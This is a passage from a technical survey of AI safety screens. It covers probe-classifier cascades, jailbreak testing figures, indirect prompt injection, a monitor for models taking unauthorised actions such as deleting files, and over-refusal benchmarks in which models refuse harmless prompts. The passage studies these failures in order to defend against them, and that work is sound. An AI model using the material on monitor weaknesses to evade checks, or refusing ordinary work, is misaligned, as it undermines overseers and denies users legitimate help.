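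Kramár and colleagues used a different cascade, which let a request through if the probe's score was very low, flagged it if the score was very high, and sent it to Gemini 2.5 Flash only if the score was in between. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or a language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also report a cascade that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which by the formula above would mean escalating no more than about 2% of requests. This design saves money on obvious attacks as well as harmless messages, but the language model never checks requests that the probe confidently misclassifies.

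### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues' final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe monitors every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the user's input together with the answer so far. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes, whereas two text classifiers agreed more often.

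The paper compares four systems, all designed to screen for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a "serious jailbreak" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals on live traffic |
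|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for input and output together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computing power than the single classifier in the second row, which uses the most of the four, and about 29 times less than the older design. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version.

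The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic compares the rate with the 0.38% of the 2025 version and calls it an 87% drop. The older design in the table is a fairer comparison, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it, so although the probe saved a great deal of money, it did not reduce refusals.

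Expert testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to discover. It did not get the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. This is encouraging, but one success is too few to measure a rate precisely. If each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success, a 95% confidence interval would run from almost zero to about 0.028 serious jailbreaks per thousand attempts, which includes the older design's rate of 0.019. The tests also used different protected models and offered different rewards. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

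### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models released in July, describes a similar design. OpenAI calls its probes activation classifiers and uses them on the two more capable models, Sol and Terra. For higher-risk uses, the classifiers monitor the model as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines it. The answer then either ends there or resumes, in which case a user with a legitimate request may notice only a pause.

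OpenAI also scans all conversations in two stages. Fast classifiers, including activation classifiers on Sol and Terra, check only whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a language model trained to reason about safety decides which category of threat the response falls into, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, which looks for signs of an attack, OpenAI's looks for a subject. A subject is probably easier to recognise and harder to disguise, but harmless content such as a biology student's homework will always go to the second stage, which takes more compute.

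The whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content in a deliberately difficult set of test cases. The report gives no false-positive rate beside these figures, so it is hard to judge how good they are, though it says the stricter cyber safeguards can inconvenience harmless users.

The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the exact policy wording, the safety model's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Anthropic reported a better outcome, but the two tests are not comparable because Anthropic's covered weapons questions in a chat, while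 the institute also tested long tasks in which the model looked for and exploited software flaws.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI kept the activation classifiers and the two-stage cascade and put more work into the model itself. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also expanded what its monitors can examine for high-risk accounts so they can catch misuse spread over several conversations.

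Astra also has a separate monitor for cases where the model, rather than the user, may be doing something wrong. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions for steps the user did not authorise, such as deleting files or transferring private data. It runs while the model works and can pause a task, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

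### Input alone, or input and output together

An input screen alone can stop most attacks in some tests. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bug bounty, the attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its trained refusals. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier too cut it to 0.5%.

OpenAI reports a smaller difference between checking prompts and checking generated text. Its monitor caught 87.7% of high-risk biology cases from the prompt, 89.7% from the generated text and 94.8% overall. In cybersecurity the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. If all three cybersecurity figures come from the same cases, checking prompts added less than one percentage point to checking the generated text. The two checks seem to miss mostly the same cybersecurity cases, so a company should not assume that using both will catch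 many more cases than using one.

Judging the input alone also causes unnecessary refusals, because a risky question does not always get a harmful answer. In *Safe Responses Matter*, a study of this problem in models that accept both images and text, Li and Zhan (2026) point out that a model may respond to a harmful request by refusing it or by warning the user about the law. An input screen blocks the exchange anyway. It also blocks harmless questions that look dangerous, because it has to treat the answer as harmful without seeing it.

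Li and Zhan's system, OutGuard, uses the main model's activations to predict whether the answer the model is writing will be harmful. For training, a language model labels finished answers, and only those that are actually harmful count as cases to block. A classifier for each layer learns which tokens matter most, because a harmful answer still contains many harmless words. OutGuard then takes a majority vote among the classifiers that performed well enough in validation. Li and Zhan report that it detects harm about as well as existing screens while refusing far fewer legitimate requests.

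OutGuard relies heavily on the main model to refuse harmful requests. It lets the exchange continue if a harmful request would normally get a refusal, so it matters most when an attacker has already overcome the model's refusal training.

The comparison in Cunningham and colleagues suggests that reading the input and answer together can both improve security and reduce refusals. Their single classifier more than halved serious jailbreaks and refused only about half as much live traffic as the separate classifiers it replaced. A classifier that reads both can use the input to interpret coded language in the answer, and the answer to work out what the user meant by an ambiguous input. The improvement in security is based on only two successful attacks against the new classifier, but this explanation is convincing.

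A classifier that checks an answer as it appears can also stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues examined answers that their output classifier had cut off and found that harmful information had already got through in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. In the earlier bug bounty, a software error let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to this error and found that the classifier had worked correctly.

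The health app must recognise a dose question before it answers, so that it can fetch the leaflet first, and it should respond to signs of an overdose at once. An input screen is the right tool for both. An output check should verify that the answer gives the correct strength of syrup.

### Files, memory and search results

The user's latest message is often a small part of the model's input, which can also include earlier messages, files, search results and notes saved from previous conversations. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found an average input of about 19,300 tokens and an average answer of about 600. A screen that checked only the latest message would let through "Please do what the attached document says" without checking the document.

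The danger may also come from someone other than the user. A web page or shared document can contain instructions meant for the model, an attack called indirect prompt injection, so even an innocent request to summarize a page can expose the model to it. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. About 2 in 1,000 still succeeded, and an assistant that works all day may read thousands of documents. Saved memory also needs checking, because the model may reread a harmful instruction stored there in every later conversation.

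Long inputs are harder to screen than short ones. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One reason is that if a probe averages its scores over a 20,000-token file, a harmful 50-token passage makes up only 0.25% of the average. Their MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring tokens instead, so the surrounding text doesn't dilute the passage's score.

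If a screen uses the highest token score, false positives become more likely as the text gets longer. Suppose each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others. A 20-token message would have a 0.02% chance of a false alarm, but a 20,000-token file would have an 18% chance. In real text, false alarms on different tokens are not independent, and averaging scores over short windows reduces the problem. Still, a company that tests its screen only on short messages may underestimate how often it blocks people who upload long reports.

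## Testing the screen and setting its threshold

Suppose a chat service receives a million messages a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its screen catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Each day it therefore catches 95 harmful messages and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. The table shows how this percentage, called precision, changes as the false-positive rate falls.

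| False-positive rate | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The middle row is close to the refusal rate that Anthropic measured on live traffic for Constitutional Classifiers++. Five out of six flags in that row are wrong. Better recall would hardly improve precision. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, even a screen that caught all 100 harmful messages would have a precision of 2%.

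The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds that a flagged message is harmful = odds that any message is harmful × recall / false-positive rate.

In the first row, recall is 190 times the false-positive rate, but the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 53 that a flagged input is a true positive.

The same problem affects other searches for rare events. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for made-up references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are made up, 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags are real. The formula above implies that its recall is only about twice its false-positive rate.

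A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors meant to predict a model's unethical actions, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. At that rate, the screen in the first row would have a precision of 94%.

The overall false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are blocked. Suppose 1,000 of the million messages come from biologists, and all 500 false alarms in the middle row fall on them. The screen then wrongly blocks half of the biologists' messages and nobody else's, but its overall false-positive rate is still 0.05%. This is an extreme case, but a screen for biological weapons will make most of its mistakes on messages about biology. A provider should measure the false-positive rate separately for each group of users likely to trigger the screen.

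### Several checks in a row

A request has to pass every check in the product. If each of *n* checks wrongly flags a share *f* of legitimate requests, and the checks make their mistakes independently, the share blocked by at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If five independent checks each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, together they block 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98⁵). The team behind each check may consider 2% acceptable without noticing the combined rate. That rate would be 2% if all five checks blocked the same requests, and 10% if no two blocked the same one.

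A stack of checks can refuse more harmless prompts than the formula predicts, even though real checks often react to the same words, which might be expected to lower the total. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of 100 harmless test prompts, compared with the 81% predicted by assuming independence. Tested individually, the safeguards had refused only 60% of the prompts between them. Some safeguards change the text that the model reads, and in combination they caused refusals that none had caused alone. A company should therefore test the whole product as well as its parts.

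False positives also add up with repeated use. If errors are independent, a person who sends 20 messages a day through a screen with a 0.5% false-positive rate has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. An automated assistant that makes 1,000 screened calls during a long task has a 39% chance of being interrupted, even with a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

### A cost rule for the threshold

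The rule behind the safety margin, to block when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, also gives a screen its threshold. With *H* as the harm from a missed harmful request and *C* as the cost of a wrongful block, solving for the probability *p* gives

*t* = *C* / (*C* + *H*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also counts any harm or benefit from correct decisions. *C* is then how much worse it is to block a legitimate request than to answer it, and *H* is how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to block it. Only the ratio of *H* to *C* affects the threshold, so a company doesn't need to put either in dollars.

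A chat service needs to measure every cost from the same starting point. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a well-known German credit dataset, which assigned different costs to turning away good and bad borrowers even though the bank's cash flow was the same in both cases. A chat service could make a similar mistake by counting the same subscription twice, as a cost of blocking and as a benefit of answering, which would make the threshold too high.

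A company can also apply the rule to totals, without knowing the probability for any single message. Suppose lowering the threshold would raise recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. The service with a million messages would catch five more harmful messages a day and wrongly block about 4,500 more legitimate ones. The change is worthwhile only if missing a harmful message is more than 900 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one.

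The base rate and *C* are uncertain, as is *H*, which nobody can measure well for rare disasters. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who read 10,000 random messages would find one harmful message on average and would have a 37% chance of finding none. Reading only the flagged messages takes much less time, but it can't show how many harmful messages the screen missed. *C* is hard to estimate because a user who is wrongly refused may leave without complaining.

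Besides allowing or blocking a message, a screen can send doubtful ones to a stronger reviewer. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies this option for prompt injection, in which text is written to override a model's instructions. An illustrative example in the paper assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrongful block, 100 to a missed attack and 0.5 to a review. If the reviewer never made a mistake, review would have the lowest expected penalty for any message with between a 0.5% and a 50% chance of being an attack.

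Lan and colleagues set their reviewer, GPT-5.5, to miss as few attacks as possible, and at that setting it flagged 98.6% of the harmless examples in the tuning set. In the main test, the combined systems missed fewer than 1% of attacks only when they sent more than 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, and they then blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. The reviewer took almost four seconds per message, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the small classifiers.

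### Calibration

The cost rule needs a probability. A classifier's score can be used as one only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the messages that score 0.9 are harmful. Some guard models don't produce a score and only write "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) gets a score from the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its verdict.

To check calibration, testers sort messages into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its messages that are harmful. The average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Testers also use the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is a message's score and *y* is 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Lower values mean better performance on both measures.

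A score can be calibrated in the laboratory and badly wrong in a product because the base rate is different. Suppose developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. Elkan shows how to convert its score *p* to a probability *p*′ for traffic with base rate *b*:

*p*′ = *b* × *p* / (*b* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)).

If *b* is 1 in 10,000, the correction turns a score of 0.99 into a probability of about 1%. Developers can also run the correction backwards to set the threshold. When *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the 0.1% cut-off corresponds to a score of 0.91 on this classifier. A developer who skipped the correction and set the threshold at 0.001 would block far too much.

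The formula assumes that only the proportion of harmful messages has changed, so harmful and harmless messages each still look like those in the training data. Attackers who invent new wording break that assumption.

A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling. It divides the classifier's raw score *z* by a number *T* before converting it to a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

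Developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of labelled examples. A *T* above 1 pulls the classifier's probabilities towards 50%. Adjusting *T* never changes which of two messages scores higher, so it can't correct a classifier that ranks them wrongly.

Lan and colleagues showed this limit with Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger version missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks. Scaling raised the average attack probability it gave the missed attacks from 1.1% to 28.7%. This made the classifier less overconfident, but it still missed exactly the same attacks. Both sets of probabilities were still badly calibrated on the test data, 88% of which were attacks.

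Chen had much better results with COGNIT-Guard on Chinese legal and compliance questions. Training on similar material cut false alarms from 85 to one among the 238 legitimate questions, and missed violations from 57 to six out of 369. Expected calibration error fell from 5.4% to 1.1%.

Most of the improvement came from training on labelled legal questions rather than from calibration in the narrow sense. Before training, a randomly chosen violation had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen legitimate question. Training raised this to 99.7%, which temperature scaling could not have done. When Chen kept the sensitive legal terms in a message and changed only the words that marked it as a question, the untrained model still assigned it a high probability of harm. The trained model gave such questions an average probability of 0.3%, compared with 99.2% for attacks.

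One false alarm in 238 questions also leaves the false-positive rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07% to 2.3%. At the upper end, the screen would block about one legitimate question in 43. On a broader Chinese safety test, it flagged 24.7% of harmless items before the legal training and 27.0% afterwards. Chen then added 458 general safety examples to the training, which reduced the rate to 19.8% without increasing false alarms on the legal questions.

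### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Ordinary messages are a poor test of over-refusal because most are easy. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives false-positive rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for its probes on answers to questions from five ordinary collections, including school mathematics and basic programming. A screen could do equally well on these and still block most questions about poisons.

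Test writers therefore look for harmless requests that share words with harmful ones. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe prompts include questions about how not to "bomb" a test at school, how to choke an opponent in judo, and how to stage a massacre for a TV show. Without the unsafe prompts, a screen that allowed everything would get a perfect score.

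The makers of the health app could write similar pairs. "How much antihistamine can a toddler have for hives?" is a normal question, while "How much antihistamine will keep a toddler asleep on a flight?" is about drugging a child for convenience. A screen that reacts only to "antihistamine" and "toddler" will treat both the same way and get one of them wrong.

Other details can reveal which prompts are harmful, such as greater length or more technical words. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 18 leading models on biology research prompts in several tiers of risk, checks that prompt lengths are similar across tiers and that no technical keyword appears in only one tier. Chen started from legal consultations, questions from businesses and deliberate attacks. Two specialists labelled each message independently, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. Chen also removed 28 violations that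 appeared in both the training and test files, since a model can get those right by memorising them.

XSTest is easy for current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on several public test sets in August 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, and an answer counted as a refusal only if two other models both classified it as one. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused. OR-Bench-Hard is the difficult part of OR-Bench, an older over-refusal test, and FalseReject is a newer set.

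| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals written by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, blocks by Anthropic's classifiers | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

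XSTest can still expose a crude screen, but it no longer separates good models from each other, as the other two sets do. Opus 5 looks like the least restrictive model on OR-Bench-Hard if you count only the refusals it wrote. Adding the classifier blocks, which make up almost three-quarters of the total, brings it to 23.6%.

Those classifiers blocked a slightly larger share of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts (17.4%) than of the harmful StrongREJECT prompts (16.3%). Anthropic's classifiers cover particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the model's own training handles most other harmful requests. Opus 5 itself refused another 80.8% of the StrongREJECT prompts. Still, the comparison suggests that the classifiers are sensitive to harmless prompts that resemble their target subjects.

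How testers count refusals also affects the measured rate. Some search for stock opening phrases such as "I'm sorry". Jordan found that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% over all the prompts, including the harmful ones, while the judges found 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the same method gave 7.0%, while the judges found 11.5%.

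Separate screens do worse on XSTest than these models. LR-Guard, the fast screen from Islam and colleagues, flagged 10 safe prompts (a 4% false-positive rate) and missed nine unsafe ones (4.5%). ARBITER, the slower model it learned from, flagged 12 safe prompts and missed six unsafe ones, so LR-Guard raised two fewer false alarms but missed three more unsafe prompts.

The same version of LR-Guard wrongly flagged 6.1% of safe prompts in the test set from its own training collection and 40.1% in another collection, AEGIS2.0. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 wrongly flagged 16.5% there. Part of the gap may come from training a screen on labels that define "unsafe" differently from the labels it is tested on. A company that expected 4% false alarms based on XSTest could see ten times as many.

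### An input gate with and without output review

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested whether reviewing some answers works better than screening requests alone. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability instead of a written answer. The researchers used it to protect a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 720 harmful prompts and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

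Without protection, the small model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the safe ones. Blocking every prompt with a Jev score of at least 0.5 reduced the share of harmful prompts answered to 2.4% but raised the share of safe prompts refused to 10.8%.

A second design blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and allowed those below 0.3. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev reviewed it before the user received it. This design answered 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of safe ones. It refused far fewer safe prompts than the first design, mostly because its threshold was more lenient. For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted both designs until they refused the same share of safe prompts.

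| Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered, input gate only | Harmful prompts answered, with output review |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

At the 4% budget, the difference is about five harmful prompts out of 720. Output review still adds work, since Jev had to check the answers to 3% of all prompts. The researchers chose these thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure the results, which makes both designs look better than they would on new prompts.

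They then chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, limiting refusals of safe prompts to 10%, and tested them on the other 40%. Both designs answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14% of safe ones. With its best thresholds, the second design didn't use output review, so the earlier gain disappeared. Both designs exceeded the 10% limit, probably because the tuning set had only about 150 safe prompts. A company that promises a maximum false-positive rate should tune to a lower rate and confirm the result on messages it did not use for tuning.

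Review did help with some individual prompts. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the simple gate blocked it. The answer scored 0.03, so the second design let it through. But a researcher judged that six of the 13 answers blocked by the review were safe. Jev scored each answer without the question, which may explain some of these mistakes. The study therefore provides little evidence about classifiers that assess the question and answer together, such as Anthropic's.

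A threshold that works well for one kind of attack may also miss most attacks of another kind. At 0.5, Jev's input gate stopped almost all the harmful requests in this study. In the prompt-injection test by Lan and colleagues, Jev missed 64.9% of attacks at the same threshold. When they limited false positives to 1%, Jev caught only 12.5% of attacks, which was the best result of the four models they compared.

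### What the test sets miss

Test sets are far too small to confirm the low false-alarm rates that large services need. A screen that raises no false alarms on XSTest's 250 safe prompts could still have a true rate as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. Those messages would also need to resemble what people really send, unlike XSTest's trick questions.

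Live traffic provides enough messages for testing, but someone still has to decide which flags were wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out that privacy rules and contracts may prevent staff from reading those messages. It tests whether a second model can predict if a screen's decision was correct, using labelled examples from other datasets. For the weakest of three screens, assuming that every decision was correct was right 58% of the time on average across 13 datasets, while GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, judged the decisions correctly 84% of the time.

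This worked only because GPT-5.4 could read the messages. Under stricter privacy rules, the second model might receive only a scrambled numerical representation of each message. With that input, accuracy changed by between -0.5 and +3.1 percentage points, depending on the screen. The method is promising when software is allowed to read private messages but people are not, though it barely works if software can't read them either.

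Many of the best-known tests are in English. Chen also tried a second untrained model on the Chinese legal questions, and it flagged 215 of the 238 legitimate ones. Chen tested only in Chinese, so the results can't separate the effect of the language from that of the legal subject. Either way, an English score would not have revealed the problem to a Chinese legal service. The health app's testers should include questions in every language its users write, with the spelling mistakes a parent might make when typing in a hurry.

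Requests from professional users need separate tests too. Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users’ wellbeing and bias. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model’s score on a test of graduate-level science falls from 93% to 56% if refusals count as failures. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refused more legitimate ones. A general test would probably miss both problems because it contains few questions from scientists and security specialists.

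Wrong labels can distort the results in either direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a recheck of its smaller model's errors, which found that most of the harmful prompts the model seemed to miss were actually harmless. Correcting the labels cut its miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Only 3% of its false alarms were labelling mistakes, so the screen was too strict. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports instead that a notable share of its own screen's false alarms were defensible, and that the true false-positive rate is lower than the benchmark suggests. Developers have a reason to blame the labels, so independent reviewers should check them without knowing what the screen decided.

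Even a correct label on the request doesn't show whether the answer was harmful. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a harmful prompt as "answered" if a reply reached the user and contained none of 14 refusal phrases. One of them read 40 such replies from the unprotected model and judged six to be safe. The model might, for example, have misunderstood the request or given useless advice. The 73.2% answer rate therefore overstates how often that model gave harmful help.

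Partial answers are even harder to classify. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models on biology prompts, counts any substantive answer as a non-refusal, even if it is incomplete or includes warnings. It counts a response as a refusal if it gives general information instead of what the user requested. *RefusalBench* tracks partial compliance separately. A model that explains the science but omits the dangerous steps could therefore score quite differently on the two tests, even though its answers are equally safe.

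For the health app, a tester who records only whether the parent got an answer would count "Give 7.5 ml" as a success. The tester also has to check whether the reply named the strength of the syrup.

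## Checking that retrieved passages are enough to answer

An evidence gate has to check whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question, because a search by meaning always returns its closest matches, even when nothing in the library contains the answer. If the passages are not enough, the right next step depends on what is missing.

Suppose a parent asks the health app, "How many ml of paracetamol syrup can I give my two-year-old?" The table shows what the gate should do as the app gathers more information.

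| What the app has | Enough to answer? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A page on how paracetamol lowers a fever | No. It says nothing about doses. | Search again |
| A leaflet that gives 180 mg for ages 2 to 3 | No. The parent asked for millilitres. | Search again |
| The leaflet, plus a page listing syrups of 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml | No. The dose is 7.5 ml of one syrup or 3.6 ml of the other. | Ask which syrup the parent has |
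| Both pages, plus the parent's reply that the bottle says 120 mg per 5 ml | Yes, 7.5 ml. | Answer |

Every page in the table is relevant. In the third row, more searching wouldn't help because the missing fact is the strength printed on the parent's bottle. The app could give both volumes, each with its strength, and the pages would support that, but a tired parent might pick the wrong one.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if some answer to it is plausible given the information in the passages. Whoever applies this test doesn't need to know the right answer. They may combine several facts but not assume a connection that the passages leave out. If the passages allow several answers, they must also contain enough information to choose between them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali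 lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille shows that the country is France.

The definition requires only a plausible answer, which may be false. An old leaflet with the wrong dose would therefore pass, so the gate's reliability depends on the accuracy of the documents in the library.

### What models do when evidence is missing

A company could skip the separate check and instruct the model to abstain when the passages fall short. Models follow that instruction poorly.

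In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma 2 27B gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages and to 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. They suggest that having any passages makes a model more confident, so it guesses when it would otherwise have abstained. This is plausible, but the two figures probably cover different sets of questions. In Joren and colleagues' breakdown, the rate without passages is for the whole test, while the rate with insufficient passages is only for the questions whose passages fell short, and those questions may be harder.

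Gemma did better on a set of 115 questions for which people had judged the passages by hand. The table shows how it and three other models from 2024 performed.

| Model | Wrong with sufficient evidence | Wrong with insufficient evidence | Abstained with insufficient evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
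| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate model when the evidence was sufficient, but it gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions with insufficient evidence. There were only 52 such questions, so each one accounts for about two percentage points.

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, ran a larger test on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, and told it to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions without sufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions with it.

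A larger model did not reliably solve the problem. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence and wrongly refused 27.0% of those that had it. Qwen3-32B wrongly refused only 11.7%, but it answered 48.7% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence. None of the 12 models was a leading commercial model, so products built on stronger models may do better.

The most recent figures for leading models come from a test of memory, in which the model gets no passages. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Their company, Artificial Analysis, uses it to calculate a "hallucination rate":

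wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the full answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, so its later figures aren't directly comparable with these. On the new version, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

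Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall result, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. This implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57% (12 out of 21), meaning that it guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. How often a model guesses seems to depend more on how its developer trained it than on how much it knows.

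A company choosing a model for the health app should consider these rates, but it should also test the model with retrieved passages, because a model that declines to give a dose from memory might still infer one from a leaflet that gives only part of the dosing information.

### Coverage and the error rate among answers

Two numbers describe how well a gate works:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

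selective error = wrong answers / questions answered.

A gate that refuses everything makes no errors but has zero coverage, so neither number means much without the other.

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, and the retrieved passages are sufficient for 700 of them ("answerable") and insufficient for 300 ("unanswerable"). Without a gate, the model answers every question and is wrong on 10% of the answerable ones and 66% of the unanswerable ones. A gate lets through 90% of the answerable questions and 20% of the unanswerable ones. All these numbers are invented, though the 66% is close to Gemma's result.

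| | Questions | Wrong answers without the gate | Answered with the gate | Wrong answers with the gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answerable | 700 | 70 | 630 | 63 |
| Unanswerable | 300 | 198 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 268 | 690 | 103 |

The gate cuts selective error, the error rate on answered questions, from about 27% to 15%, but it also cuts coverage from 100% to 69%. It refuses 70 questions for which the passages were sufficient. Most of the remaining errors are also on questions with sufficient passages, so a stricter gate would do little to reduce them.

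The benefit also depends on how often retrieval fails. If only 50 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the same gate would reduce selective error from 12.8% to 10.6%. It would refuse 95 answerable questions to stop 40 unanswerable ones. Improving the library therefore makes a gate less useful, so a company should measure the share of unanswerable questions before adding one.

A gate also blocks some answers that would have been right. In the example with 300 unanswerable questions, the model would have answered about 34% of them correctly. In total, the gate prevents 165 wrong answers but also blocks 145 right ones. That is worthwhile for questions about children's medicine but may not be for film trivia.

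Models often answer correctly even when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 did so in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes the model had learned the answer in training, or had learned the one fact missing from the passages. On a yes-or-no question, it could also be right by chance.

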